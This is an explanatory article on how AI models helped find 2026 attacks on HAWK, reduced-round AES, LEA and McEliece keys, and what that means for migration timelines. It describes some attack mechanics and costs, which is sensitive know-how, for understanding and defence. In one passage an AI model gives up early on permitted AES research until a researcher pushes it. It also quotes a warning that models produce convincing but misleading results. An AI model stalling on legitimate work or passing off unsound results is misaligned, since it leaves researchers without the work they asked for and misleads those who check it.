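# Could AI-assisted cryptanalysis bring forward the breaking of public-key encryption?

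## What it means to break a public-key scheme, and how the date is reckoned

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met communicate securely over a network that anyone can read. Each user has a pair of keys, one public and one secret. Web browsers, messaging apps, payment systems, software updates and cryptocurrencies all use public-key schemes. The security of these schemes depends on a few mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve fast enough. Cryptanalysis is the search for faster ways to solve them, and until recently people did nearly all of it. In 2026 AI systems did a substantial part of the research behind several new attacks, raising the question of whether they could bring forward the date when someone can read or forge what public-key schemes protect.

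### What the schemes do

A secure web connection combines three tools, as Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, explains in *NIST's pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022). A symmetric cipher scrambles the traffic with a single key that both sides hold. Key exchange lets the two sides agree on that key even if an eavesdropper sees every message between them. Digital signatures show the browser that it has reached the real website and not an impostor. Symmetric ciphers are, as far as anyone knows, safe even against quantum computers, but key exchange and signatures, the public-key parts, are exposed to them.

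RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, is the oldest scheme still in wide use. The owner of a key picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the product N. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message or check a signature, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt messages or sign them. In RSA-2048, N is 2,048 bits long, or a little over 600 decimal digits. A laptop can multiply the primes in an instant, but nobody has published a way to recover them from N in any reasonable time.

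Elliptic-curve schemes depend on a different problem. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, Alice picks a secret number s and sends g^s, where g is a public value. Bob picks r and sends g^r. Both can now compute g^(rs), but an eavesdropper would first have to work out s from g^s, which is the discrete logarithm problem. The elliptic-curve version replaces ordinary numbers with points on a curve, which makes the problem harder for a given size, so the messages can be shorter.

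No one has proved that factoring or computing discrete logarithms is hard. Designers take the best attack in the open literature, estimate how much computation it needs, and choose a key size that makes the attack infeasible with some margin. This security estimate depends on the best known attack, so a new idea can suddenly shrink the margin for existing keys, even if computers get no faster.

### Lattice schemes, in small numbers

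The newest public-key schemes rest on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from many noisy linear equations. Suppose the secret is the pair (2, 1), and all arithmetic wraps around at 97, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Alice publishes three equations in the unknowns x and y:

- 34x + 71y ≈ 43
- 58x + 12y ≈ 30
- 9x + 85y ≈ 6

The exact right-hand sides would be 42, 31 and 6, but Alice has added small errors of +1, −1 and 0. Without the errors, solving the first two equations by elimination, as taught in school algebra, gives the secret, (2, 1). With them, the same method gives (43, 21), which is far from the secret and misses the third equation by 32. Elimination multiplies the equations by large numbers, which also enlarges the errors until they obscure the answer.

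With two unknowns, an attacker can try all 9,409 pairs. Real schemes have far too many possible secrets for this. One example is Kyber, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2024 as ML-KEM. An IETF (2023) draft describes its public key as a matrix A and a vector t = As + e, where s is the secret and e is the noise. All arithmetic wraps around at 3,329. The secret consists of two, three or four blocks of 256 numbers, depending on the security level, so the attacker faces 512, 768 or 1,024 unknowns.

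The key exchange resembles Diffie–Hellman, and *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) works through the parallel in code. Alice sends her t. Bob picks a secret vector r and sends r multiplied by A. Each side then combines its own secret with the other's message to get the same product of r, A and s. In the real scheme, noise makes the two results differ slightly, and rounding removes the difference. ML-DSA, the companion standard for signatures, uses the same kind of public key. The signer proves knowledge of the secret by producing a vector of small numbers that fits both the public key and the message.

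Both standards give A a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes them structured lattice schemes. The pattern makes keys smaller, but an attacker might exploit it. Lattice messages are still large. Patton and Schwabe count 2,272 bytes for a key exchange with ML-KEM-768, compared with 64 bytes for X25519, a popular elliptic-curve scheme.

### What the best known attacks cost

Cryptographers measure the work an attack requires in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations. For scale, a billion machines each doing a billion operations a second would do about 2^85 operations in a year.

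The formula for the work needed to break a scheme is simplest for elliptic curves. The best known attack using an ordinary computer takes roughly as many operations as the square root of the number of points on the curve, or about 2^128 for a 256-bit curve.

For RSA the benchmark is the number field sieve, the fastest known way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. Its cost is

exp( (1.923 + o(1)) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) )

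For a 2,048-bit N, ln N is about 1,420, and its cube root is 11.24. The logarithm of 1,420 is 7.26, and raising that to the power two-thirds gives 3.75. The product of 11.24 and 3.75 is 42.1, and 1.923 times that is 81.0. Since e^81 is about 2^117, RSA-2048 has roughly 117 bits of security by this reckoning, and breaking it would take the billion machines about five billion years.

The o(1) in the formula is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as N grows. Nobody knows its value at 2,048 bits, and the calculation above treats it as zero. If it were 0.1, the answer would be 2^123. For RSA-1024 the formula gives about 2^87, so doubling the key length to 2,048 bits raises the exponent by only 30, whereas doubling the length of an elliptic-curve key doubles the exponent.

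Attacks on LWE search for a short vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The attacker can build the lattice from the public key so that the secret and the noise together form an unusually short vector. To find that vector, the attacker repeatedly solves a smaller short-vector problem inside blocks of the lattice. The dimension of those blocks, called the block size, determines how much computation the whole attack takes, and larger, noisier LWE problems require larger blocks. The best methods for a single block, lattice sieves, take about 2^(0.292 × block size) operations on ordinary computers and 2^(0.265 × block size) with the help of a quantum computer. This way of estimating an attack's difficulty is called core-SVP, after the shortest vector problem. For Kyber1024, now ML-KEM-1024, the block size is 877, which gives about 2^256 operations on ordinary computers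 and 2^232 with quantum help.

The table shows estimates for all three sizes from CRYSTALS (2021), the team that designed Kyber. The last column is a refined count of logic gates, which uses slightly different block sizes.

| Scheme | Block size | Core-SVP, ordinary | Core-SVP, quantum | Refined gate count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber512 (ML-KEM-512) | 403 | 2^118 | 2^107 | 2^151.5 |
| Kyber768 (ML-KEM-768) | 625 | 2^182 | 2^165 | 2^215 |
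| Kyber1024 (ML-KEM-1024) | 877 | 2^256 | 2^232 | 2^287 |

Core-SVP deliberately underestimates the work an attack requires, so the first row does not put ML-KEM-512 level with RSA-2048. The estimate counts one short-vector search, although the attack needs many. It also ignores the work of accessing memory, although the sieve for Kyber512 would have to store about 2^94 bits, more than two billion billion gigabytes. The quantum column is even less reliable, since the CRYSTALS team considers the quantum speed-up tenuous in practice.

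The refined count fills only some of these gaps. CRYSTALS list the open questions about their own figure, including how data moves between processors and how well an attacker could schedule the blocks, and conclude that the true figure could differ by a factor of between 2^−16 and 2^14. For Kyber512 that gives a range of about 2^135 to 2^165, and NIST's target for this level is 2^143. CRYSTALS did not think even the lowest figure would be catastrophic, given the memory the attack needs. A critic in the forum thread *Re: Kyber security level?* argued that estimates of 151 and 154 bits leave very little margin above 143, called the analyses inadequately tested, and urged NIST to withdraw its claims about Kyber's strength. PQShield (2026), a cryptography company, evaluated ML-KEM for the Japanese government's CRYPTREC programme and found that every size meets its target.

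That dispute is over a few bits either way, but a new idea can move the figures much further. Better sieving methods lowered the exponent for ordinary computers from 0.415 to 0.292, which at block size 877 reduces the figure from 2^364 to 2^256. A trick that cut the block size by a tenth would remove another 26 bits. The formulas don't account for ideas that nobody has had yet, and AI might change how often such ideas appear.

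### What a quantum computer changes

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves, in polynomial time, the problems RSA and elliptic-curve schemes rely on: factoring and discrete logarithms. It factors a number by finding the period of a repeating sequence. For example, the powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the remainders repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 2,048-bit number the period is extremely long, and an ordinary computer has no known quick way to find it. A quantum computer can process the whole sequence in superposition and use interference to reveal the period. A two-variable version of the method finds discrete logarithms, and so recovers the private keys of elliptic-curve schemes.

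The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so longer keys offer little protection. Breaking a 2,048-bit key would take on the order of 2^33 steps, against 2^117 for the number field sieve. RSA remains secure today because there is no cryptographically relevant quantum computer, meaning one large and reliable enough to run Shor's algorithm on deployed keys. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that the largest number a quantum computer had genuinely factored was still 15, though better algorithms had sharply reduced estimates of the machine an attacker would need.

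Shor's algorithm does not apply to lattices, because nobody has found a way to turn LWE into a period-finding problem. That is why NIST chose lattices for most of its first standards in post-quantum cryptography, meaning public-key schemes intended to resist quantum computers. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (Grover, Haile and colleagues, 2026) treats the threat to RSA and elliptic curves as backed by a known mechanism that awaits hardware, and the threat to the lattice schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA as dependent on a discovery that no one has made. In 2024 a researcher announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE, but withdrew the claim within days after a bug was found.

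### Four events that headlines run together

News reports apply words like "cracked" to events with very different consequences.

The most abstract kind of break is a better asymptotic algorithm, one whose running time grows more slowly than that of older methods as keys get larger. It may never be faster at the key sizes people use. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased versions of its Claude models, that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), a panel of independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking ML-KEM-512, for which the older quantum estimate is 2^107. The algorithm's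 advantage appears as the blocks in the secret get longer, but ML-KEM gains strength by adding blocks and keeps their length at 256. Still, The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the result lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices.

Reducing the computation an attack needs at real key sizes is more concrete, because it reduces an actual security margin. Anthropic's July 2026 attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was considering as a further standard, did this. It lowered the estimated work from 2^150 to 2^108 gates for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 gates for HAWK-1024, according to The Hacker News (2026). The estimate for HAWK-512 fell by a factor of about four trillion, but attacking it remained impractical.

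A practical break is an attack on a scheme at its deployed key size that an attacker has the resources to run. The closest recent example is SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key exchange that was broken in 2022. *The state of the post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2024) calls the attack "catastrophic". An ordinary computer could recover keys of the sizes SIKE's designers had proposed. SIKE had not become a standard, so the damage was small.

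An implementation flaw is a mistake in the software that runs a scheme, which attackers can exploit without breaking the underlying mathematics. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) recounts three rounds of emergency patches to Kyber software, for the flaws KyberSlash 1, KyberSlash 2 and Clangover. In each case an attacker could learn about the secret key by measuring how long the program took. Most Kyber libraries issued patches for KyberSlash. Stolen data harms the victim equally whether the attacker exploited the software or broke the scheme, but a software flaw requires only an update, whereas a practical break of the scheme forces everyone to move to a different one, which takes years.

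### Why the damage can precede the break

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once an attack exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". The quantum-computing researcher Michele Mosca expressed the consequence as an inequality. Let X be the number of years data must stay secret, Y the number of years an organisation needs to migrate to a safe scheme, and Z the number of years until the old scheme is broken. If X + Y > Z, some of the data will be exposed while it still needs to be secret.

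At the end of 2026, a clinic might have records that must stay confidential for ten years and a migration that will take four. If a practical break arrives at the end of 2038, twelve years away, some records will be exposed too early, because ten plus four exceeds twelve. A record sent in late 2030, just before the migration ends, must stay secret until late 2040, but an eavesdropper who stored it can read it two years before then. The clinic could avoid this by finishing the migration in two years instead of four.

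If AI brought the break forward by five years, to the end of 2033, the secrecy period alone would exceed the seven years that remain, and even an immediate migration would come too late to protect some data. Anything an eavesdropper has recorded since the end of 2023 would become readable while it is still sensitive. Shortening Z by a few years can therefore do harm long before the new date, and some of that harm can no longer be prevented.

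In Mosca's inequality, Z is usually the time until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer arrives. To account for AI-assisted cryptanalysis, Z has to be the time until the first practical break by any route, including a new algorithm for ordinary computers. Nobody knows how long that is, but Grover and colleagues point out that early migration is rational if there is a significant probability of a break within the secrecy period.

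The risk is lower for signatures, because a forger gains little by breaking a key that nobody trusts any more. Most signatures are safe if their owners replace the scheme in time. Keys that check software and firmware updates are harder to deal with, because devices may rely on the same key for a decade or longer.

Hybrid key exchange is a hedge against the risk, during migration, that the new scheme will be broken before the old one. Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum from the director of the US Office of Management and Budget, describes how it works in TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web pages. The browser sends two key shares, for instance one for X25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, and one for ML-KEM-768, a lattice scheme, and the server answers both. Each side then derives the session keys from the two resulting shared secrets.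 An eavesdropper has to break both schemes, so recorded traffic stays secret until the later of the two break dates. Once quantum computers can break elliptic curves, that secrecy depends on the lattice scheme alone. Vought lets each agency decide whether to use hybrids, which he regards as a resource-intensive stopgap.

### The dates to beat

The White House's executive order of June 22, 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, set the US timetable. Federal agencies must move their high-value assets and high-impact systems to post-quantum key establishment by December 31, 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by December 31, 2031. Key establishment has the earlier deadline because harvesting endangers encrypted traffic but not signatures. The order excludes national security systems. It also calls for a proposed rule that would require certain government contractors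 to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Vought's memorandum, issued two days later, set a 2035 deadline for the remaining systems. Britain's guidance is similar, with high-priority systems due by 2031 and everything by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* (2026).

These dates are policy targets, not forecasts. Vought wrote only that steady progress may yield a cryptographically relevant quantum computer in the coming decade. The targets were in force when US agencies issued new warnings about cryptography in December 2026. Parts of the internet are well ahead of them. By late October 2025, most of the human traffic that Cloudflare handles used post-quantum encryption. For everyone else, the effect of an AI-assisted attack depends on which scheme it breaks and when. A practical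 break of RSA or elliptic curves in 2029 would come while many of the most sensitive federal systems were still migrating. A practical break of ML-KEM in 2032 would affect the agencies that had met the deadline, and those without a hybrid scheme would have no fallback.

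## How AI systems carry out cryptanalysis

A neural network can attack a cipher by training on samples of the cipher's input and output until it learns to predict something about the key. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) gives as examples a 2019 attack on the cipher SPECK and attacks on LWE from 2022. In the attacks of summer 2026, a large language model instead read the published research on a scheme, looked for a weakness in the mathematics and wrote programs to test its ideas, as human cryptanalysts do.

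### From a target to a checked attack

A cryptanalyst chooses a target, proposes an idea about its structure, tests the idea on a small or weakened version, estimates the computing resources a full-size attack would need, writes out the proof or program, and checks it. If any step fails, the cryptanalyst returns to an earlier one.

People still choose the target, and sometimes they have to insist on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a researcher asking the model Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The first runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied that models give up on such problems unless pushed, and Claude rewrote the instructions for its own agents to require new ideas. Over three days of work on a harder version of the problem,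 the researcher sent only three more substantive prompts, each to keep the search from returning to simple attacks or switching to an easier cipher.

Several copies of the model work in parallel to generate ideas, with access to published papers and algebra software. In Anthropic's other project, the attack on HAWK, one copy dropped the decisive idea as infeasible and another made it work. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. People did have to work out who had each idea first. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit earlier work, a task they say is harder when AI has done much of the research.

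Testing an attack on a small version of a scheme can show with little effort that the idea is wrong, including when people rather than AI proposed it. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) described an attack on HAWK that would run in polynomial time if four number-theoretic assumptions held. The attack repeats a random trial until one succeeds, so its running time depends on how fast the chance of success falls as keys grow. Saarinen implemented it in two days using models from Anthropic and OpenAI and perhaps a few hundred prompts. At size 8, 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded. At size 16, none of 51 did, but that alone is little evidence of a lower success rate, because the rate at size 8 would give only 0.35 expected successes in 51 trials.

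The number of ideal classes, a quantity from number theory that governs how many trials the attack needs, provided stronger evidence. It rose from 242 to 87,330 when the size doubled, a factor of 361, whereas the roughly cubic growth in the original analysis would give a factor of about 8. One of the four assumptions was evidently wrong. Cong Ling, a co-author of the attack, accepted this on NIST's public mailing list and concluded that humans make mistakes and are slower than AI.

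Estimates of the work needed for a full-size attack are always extrapolations, because nobody can run an attack that takes 2^100 operations. A model can do the arithmetic, but people have to decide what to count. Straznickas and Weis, for instance, follow HAWK's designers in not counting memory.

Models also write much of the proof and the code, but they are less reliable at judging whether either is right. Saarinen finds that models can't reliably do anything very advanced from a single prompt, and has models from different companies check one another because their training differs. People still do the final check, and the time it takes depends mostly on whether the attack can be run, as the HAWK and AES projects show.

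### HAWK and the unused symmetry

NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) left HAWK as the only lattice scheme under consideration. HAWK was attractive because it signs quickly and its signatures are only 555 bytes. A participant in pqc-forum's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST's reservation that cryptographers needed a more complete understanding of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions".

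HAWK rests on a version of the lattice isomorphism problem rather than on LWE. The attacker knows the lengths and inner products of a set of vectors, but not the vectors themselves. If the secret vectors were (2, 1) and (1, 1), the public key would give their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3. A forger could use any whole-number vectors that fit these three values as a key, and a few guesses turn up (1, 2) and (1, 1). The vectors in HAWK-512 have 1,024 dimensions, which makes guessing hopeless.

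HAWK keeps keys small by packing the secret into a two-by-two matrix B. Each entry is a polynomial in ζ with n whole-number coefficients, where ζ^n = −1 and n is the number in the scheme's name. The public key is the matrix Q = B\*B, which holds the lengths and inner products. Here B\* is B transposed, with every ζ replaced by 1/ζ.

Polynomials like these have symmetries, which are substitutions for ζ that preserve sums and products. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem replaced ζ with 1/ζ. Claude used a sign flip, written τ, which replaces ζ with −ζ and so turns 3 + 5ζ − 2ζ² + ζ³ into 3 − 5ζ − 2ζ² − ζ³.

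The attack looks for the matrix V = B⁻¹τ(B), which records how the secret changes under the sign flip. An attacker who does not know B cannot compute V directly, but can write down equations that V must satisfy:

- Flipping the signs twice restores the original, so V multiplied by τ(V) gives the identity matrix, and τ(V) is the inverse of V. HAWK's secret matrix has determinant 1, and so V does too. The inverse of such a two-by-two matrix has the same entries, rearranged and with two signs changed. This turns the condition into linear equations.
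- A second set of linear equations ties V to Q and τ(Q), both of which anyone can compute from the public key.

V has 4n unknown coefficients. The whole-number solutions of the two sets of equations form a lattice of n dimensions, half the number in the lattice that earlier attacks had to search. V is one of the shortest vectors in this smaller lattice, however the designers generate the key.

The remaining tools already existed. An algorithm by Léo Ducas finds the shortest vectors of a lattice this regular by solving short-vector problems in about half its dimension, here n/2 + 1, though Straznickas and Weis needed a new proof that it works for this case. For the last step, from V to a working key, they used a method from van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*. That paper had shown that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could halve the scheme's bits of security, but nobody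 had found one until Claude did. Ducas and Pulles are both on the HAWK team, so the scheme's designers had supplied much of the attack. Matthew Green (2026), on the blog *Cryptography Engineering*, observes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools, which he thinks AI is especially good at.

The table shows how much the attack reduces the work of breaking each parameter set, measured in logic gates. HAWK-256 is a weakened version that the designers published as a challenge, and its figures are for a single short-vector search. The other two rows are for the whole attack.

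| Parameter set | Block size before | Dimension after | Cost before | Cost after, proven | Cost after, heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^74 | 2^52 | keys recovered |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^147 |

For HAWK-512, one search in dimension 257 takes about 2^86 gates, and the proof puts an upper limit of 2^21.9 on the number of searches. The total is therefore at most about 2^108 gates, 35 bits short of NIST's lowest target, 2^143. The last column uses the designers' less cautious estimation method, which assumes smaller blocks and far fewer searches. By that estimate, a billion machines each doing a billion operations a second would break HAWK-512 in less than a month, ignoring memory requirements.

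Straznickas and Weis ran the attack on increasingly large versions, taking 0.7 seconds at n = 16, 19 seconds at n = 64 and 8.6 minutes at n = 128. For HAWK-256, they recovered the private keys for two public keys within a few hours each on a 96-core server, and the designers' software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. They did not attempt HAWK-512. Anthropic's web page gives the reduction in work for HAWK-256 as 2^64 to 2^38, but the paper gives it as 2^62 to 2^38 by the core-SVP method. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) points out this mismatch. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing charges.

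The attack does not work on Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising, although Falcon uses the same polynomials. Falcon's public key is a quotient of two secret polynomials instead of lengths and inner products, so the attacker cannot write down the second set of equations. The determinant of its secret matrix is also large rather than 1, so V would no longer be unusually short. The attack fails on ML-KEM for a similar reason. ML-KEM's polynomials allow the same sign flip, but the noisy equations in its public key do not reveal any inner products of a secret basis.

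HAWK's designers could have restored the lost margin by doubling the key size, but larger keys would have removed much of the reason for choosing HAWK. They could also have moved to a number system without the extra symmetry. Anthropic told them about the attack in June 2026 and made it public on July 28. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK from the competition about 17 hours after the announcement.

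A second AI system had also made progress on the HAWK problem. An anonymous preprint dated July 17, which its author later attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, reduced the problem to searches in dimension 3n/4 + 1, or 385 for HAWK-512. This result is weaker, but *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* notes that it used a different mathematical approach, so the ability to make such progress was not confined to one company's model.

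### Seven rounds of AES

AES is a symmetric cipher, not a public-key scheme, but Anthropic's attack on it is an example of a result that nobody can run. AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's security margin. Before Anthropic's work, the best attack of the same kind on seven rounds dated from 2013.

In that attack, the attacker prepares a huge table of the patterns that the four middle rounds can produce, guesses nine bytes of key material in the outer rounds, and checks whether the resulting pattern is in the table. Claude found a way to avoid guessing one of the nine bytes. AES processes each byte with a fixed substitution built on inversion, the equivalent of taking 1/x in a number system with 256 elements. As a result, the unknown byte only scales and shifts the pattern. Claude constructed a fingerprint of the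 pattern that stays the same under any scaling and shift, so the attacker can check for a match without knowing that byte.

This cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256, but each fingerprint takes work to compute. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini (2026) measure that work in table lookups, counting 160 lookups as one encryption. The old attack ran its main loop 2^96 times at 1,280 lookups each, or 2^99 encryptions in total. Computing the fingerprint naively would have taken about 2^19 lookups each time and made the new attack slightly slower than the old one. Claude reduced the 2^19 lookups to 1,690, which brought the total to 2^91.4 encryptions. Further savings that depend more on how the work is counted bring it to 2^89.3.

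Reports of the speed-up vary, but Anthropic's own figure is a factor of 200 to 800, and it applies only to running time. The attacker still has to obtain the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which is by far the attack's largest requirement. In a version that balances time, data and memory, the improvement is only 2.7 bits, or a factor of about 6.5.

The discovery took Claude about a week and again cost about $100,000. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They ran the attack on a miniature AES with 24-bit keys and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES they recovered all 50 keys they tried, but had to use knowledge of the key to skip two steps that no computer could carry out. They also had a computer-checked proof, written in the language Lean, that wrong guesses rarely match the table. The proof assumes that wrong guesses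 produce random-looking patterns, which they could only test by experiment.

Human specialists found a similar improvement at about the same time, or soon after. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, by four academics (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), reached a preprint archive on July 29, one day after Anthropic's announcement. It speeds up the same 2013 attack by exploiting the same inversion step. The improvement was within reach of experts, but Anthropic's two researchers were not experts in cryptography.

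### McEliece

The McEliece cryptosystem, nearly 50 years old, is the main alternative to lattices for post-quantum encryption. Its public key is a matrix that turns a message into a longer codeword, to which the sender adds random errors. The key's owner knows a hidden structure in the matrix, a Goppa code, that makes the errors easy to remove. The matrix should look random to everyone else. ISO, the international standards body, adopted the modern version, Classic McEliece, in June 2026.

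AI experiments led Saarinen to a new attack on some McEliece keys, which he presented in August 2026. The attack builds on Hemmert and Wiemers's method for detecting Goppa codes. *HOVER* (Saarinen, 2026) replaces the slowest part of the key-recovery version, a search for hidden directions, with ordinary linear algebra. In a McEliece challenge run by the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates in 2023 and 2024, the hardest key anyone broke was TII-83. HOVER recovered the key of TII-252 in just over six minutes on a 12-core laptop.

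The 252 in TII-252 measures the work of a crude brute-force search in bits, so it greatly overstates the key's security. HOVER works only when the polynomial that defines the code has a low degree. TII-252 uses degree 11, whereas the smallest Classic McEliece parameter set uses degree 64.

In the same month, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026) published a broader result in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*. They gave an algorithm that distinguishes a McEliece public key from a random matrix in quasi-polynomial time, and extended it to an attack that would decrypt messages if certain conjectures hold. They estimate that decryption would take n^O(log n) operations, where n is the length of the code. This estimate is of little use for judging the security of real keys because it leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified. For the smallest Classic McEliece code,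 which has length 3,488, the formula gives about 2^138 operations if the constant is 1 and about 2^277 if it is 2.

Telling a key from a random matrix does not by itself threaten Classic McEliece, because its security proofs do not assume that nobody can do it. The decryption attack would threaten it, but Ghoshal and colleagues could not test the full attack on the codes that Classic McEliece uses. By mid-August, Saarinen had found no convincing evidence for or against the attack. *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, a later paper by Saarinen (2026), gives the number of bit operations that recovering a key would take. One reduced version of the code would be enough, instead of the four or five in the original analysis, but only if the tests identify enough of the hidden values.

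Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, tried to go further and proposed a way to recover the whole key from essentially one run of the algorithm. Within about a week, Apon (2026) published a rebuttal, *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*. Vedenev had assumed that the equations collected at different positions were independent, but experiments on proper Goppa codes contradicted this.

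HOVER is the McEliece result that counts as evidence about AI, and it was also by far the easiest to settle. Saarinen published the recovered keys, which anyone can check with the challenge's official scripts. There is no similar test to settle the dispute over the decryption attack.

### What is easy to check and what is not

One argument that AI will speed up cryptanalysis is that proposed attacks can be tested automatically. A developer can generate a random key, hide it and see whether an attack recovers it. This suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. It also suits long unattended searches, because the system can discard failed attacks itself.

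Researchers can test an attack directly if it is practical to run. Anthropic reports that Claude found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, that recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best published attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, far more than anyone could collect. Anthropic had not finished analysing Claude's attack when it announced it, but was already much more confident in it than in the AES result, because it could pick random keys and check that the attack recovered them.

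Green writes, however, that models are good at producing real results but much better at producing misleading ones that look real. An attack like the one on HAWK is easy to confirm because others can run the code. But experts have to check a subtle speed-up of an attack that nobody can run, and Green expects this to slow progress for a while. Computer-checked proofs help only partly, since an expert still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. They also cannot fully verify results that rest on unproven assumptions, such as the decryption attack on McEliece and the standard running-time estimate for the number field sieve.

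For public-key schemes, progress toward a practical break is harder to verify than the break itself. Anyone could confirm the factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, by multiplying them. A forged signature or a recovered ML-KEM key would be just as convincing. But progress usually comes in steps that produce no such proof. Better lattice sieves improved the estimates for keys that remained far out of reach, and a panel of cryptographers had to assess what the lattice algorithm of November 2026 meant for real keys. Researchers can time a faster factoring or sieving method on smaller instances, but it is uncertain whether the gain persists at full size.

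AI can take over some of the checking. Saarinen's refutation of the polynomial-time attack on HAWK appeared ten days after the original paper. In August 2026 he also asked a model to formalise a claimed quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely related to lattice problems. It formalised the algorithm but could not formalise the proof, and two of the lemmas looked wrong. Three other researchers then showed that the algorithm does not solve the problem. In both cases AI helped to find an error, which takes only one counterexample, whereas accepting an attack requires someone to be satisfied with every step.

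### More labour, and where it pays

The other argument for acceleration is that AI systems could add to a small human workforce. Green writes that too few people have ever worked on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even on RSA, for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. If only a few hundred specialists work on a given problem, AI systems could multiply the effort within months.

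At $100,000 for each attack, $100 million could pay for 1,000 projects like the one on HAWK. They would yield fewer than 1,000 attacks, because the $100,000 figure comes from two projects that succeeded, and some of the 1,000 would fail. Checking the results would soon become the constraint. If every project produced a claim that took two researchers a month to verify, as the AES attack did, verification would take about 167 person-years, or more than half a year's work for a field of 300 specialists. Anthropic also predicts that human researchers will become the bottleneck.

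Extra labour also achieves the most where little earlier work has been done, and the results of 2026 largely fit that pattern. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that Claude models broke the full-strength version of SpoC, an encryption design that never became a deployed standard, with only two queries. HAWK, first published in 2022, lost a large part of its security. AES, a standard for 25 years, lost 2.7 bits of security in a version with three rounds removed. Anthropic reports improvements of less than a factor of ten in attacks on the hash function SHA-1 and the stream cipher Salsa20, which have also been studied for a long time.

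These targets differ in structure as well as age. Designers make symmetric ciphers messy, whereas a public-key scheme needs mathematical structure so that the private key's owner can reverse an operation that nobody else can. Green expects AI to find more to exploit in that structure. RSA and elliptic curves are old and highly structured, so neither HAWK nor AES is a good guide to how they would fare against AI.

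Long study of a problem doesn't guarantee that it will stay unsolved, either. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1939, by finding a counterexample in three dimensions. This kind of answer suits AI best because anyone can check it by calculation.

A failed search by an AI system is also weaker evidence that a scheme is secure than a failed search by people. Anthropic reports that within a year, language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. If a search for flaws in RSA or ML-KEM finds nothing, whoever ran it can repeat it with the next model for about the same price.

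## AI and attacks on lattice schemes

Governments and companies are moving to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so a successful attack on lattices would do the most harm to those who had migrated on time. Since 2022, researchers have trained neural networks to recover LWE secrets from the public equations, but this has worked only on unusually weak keys. In 2026, large language models began to find new algorithms for lattice problems. These algorithms apply to whole families of schemes, but none has yet reduced the work of breaking a key of the size people use.

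### Neural networks trained on LWE samples

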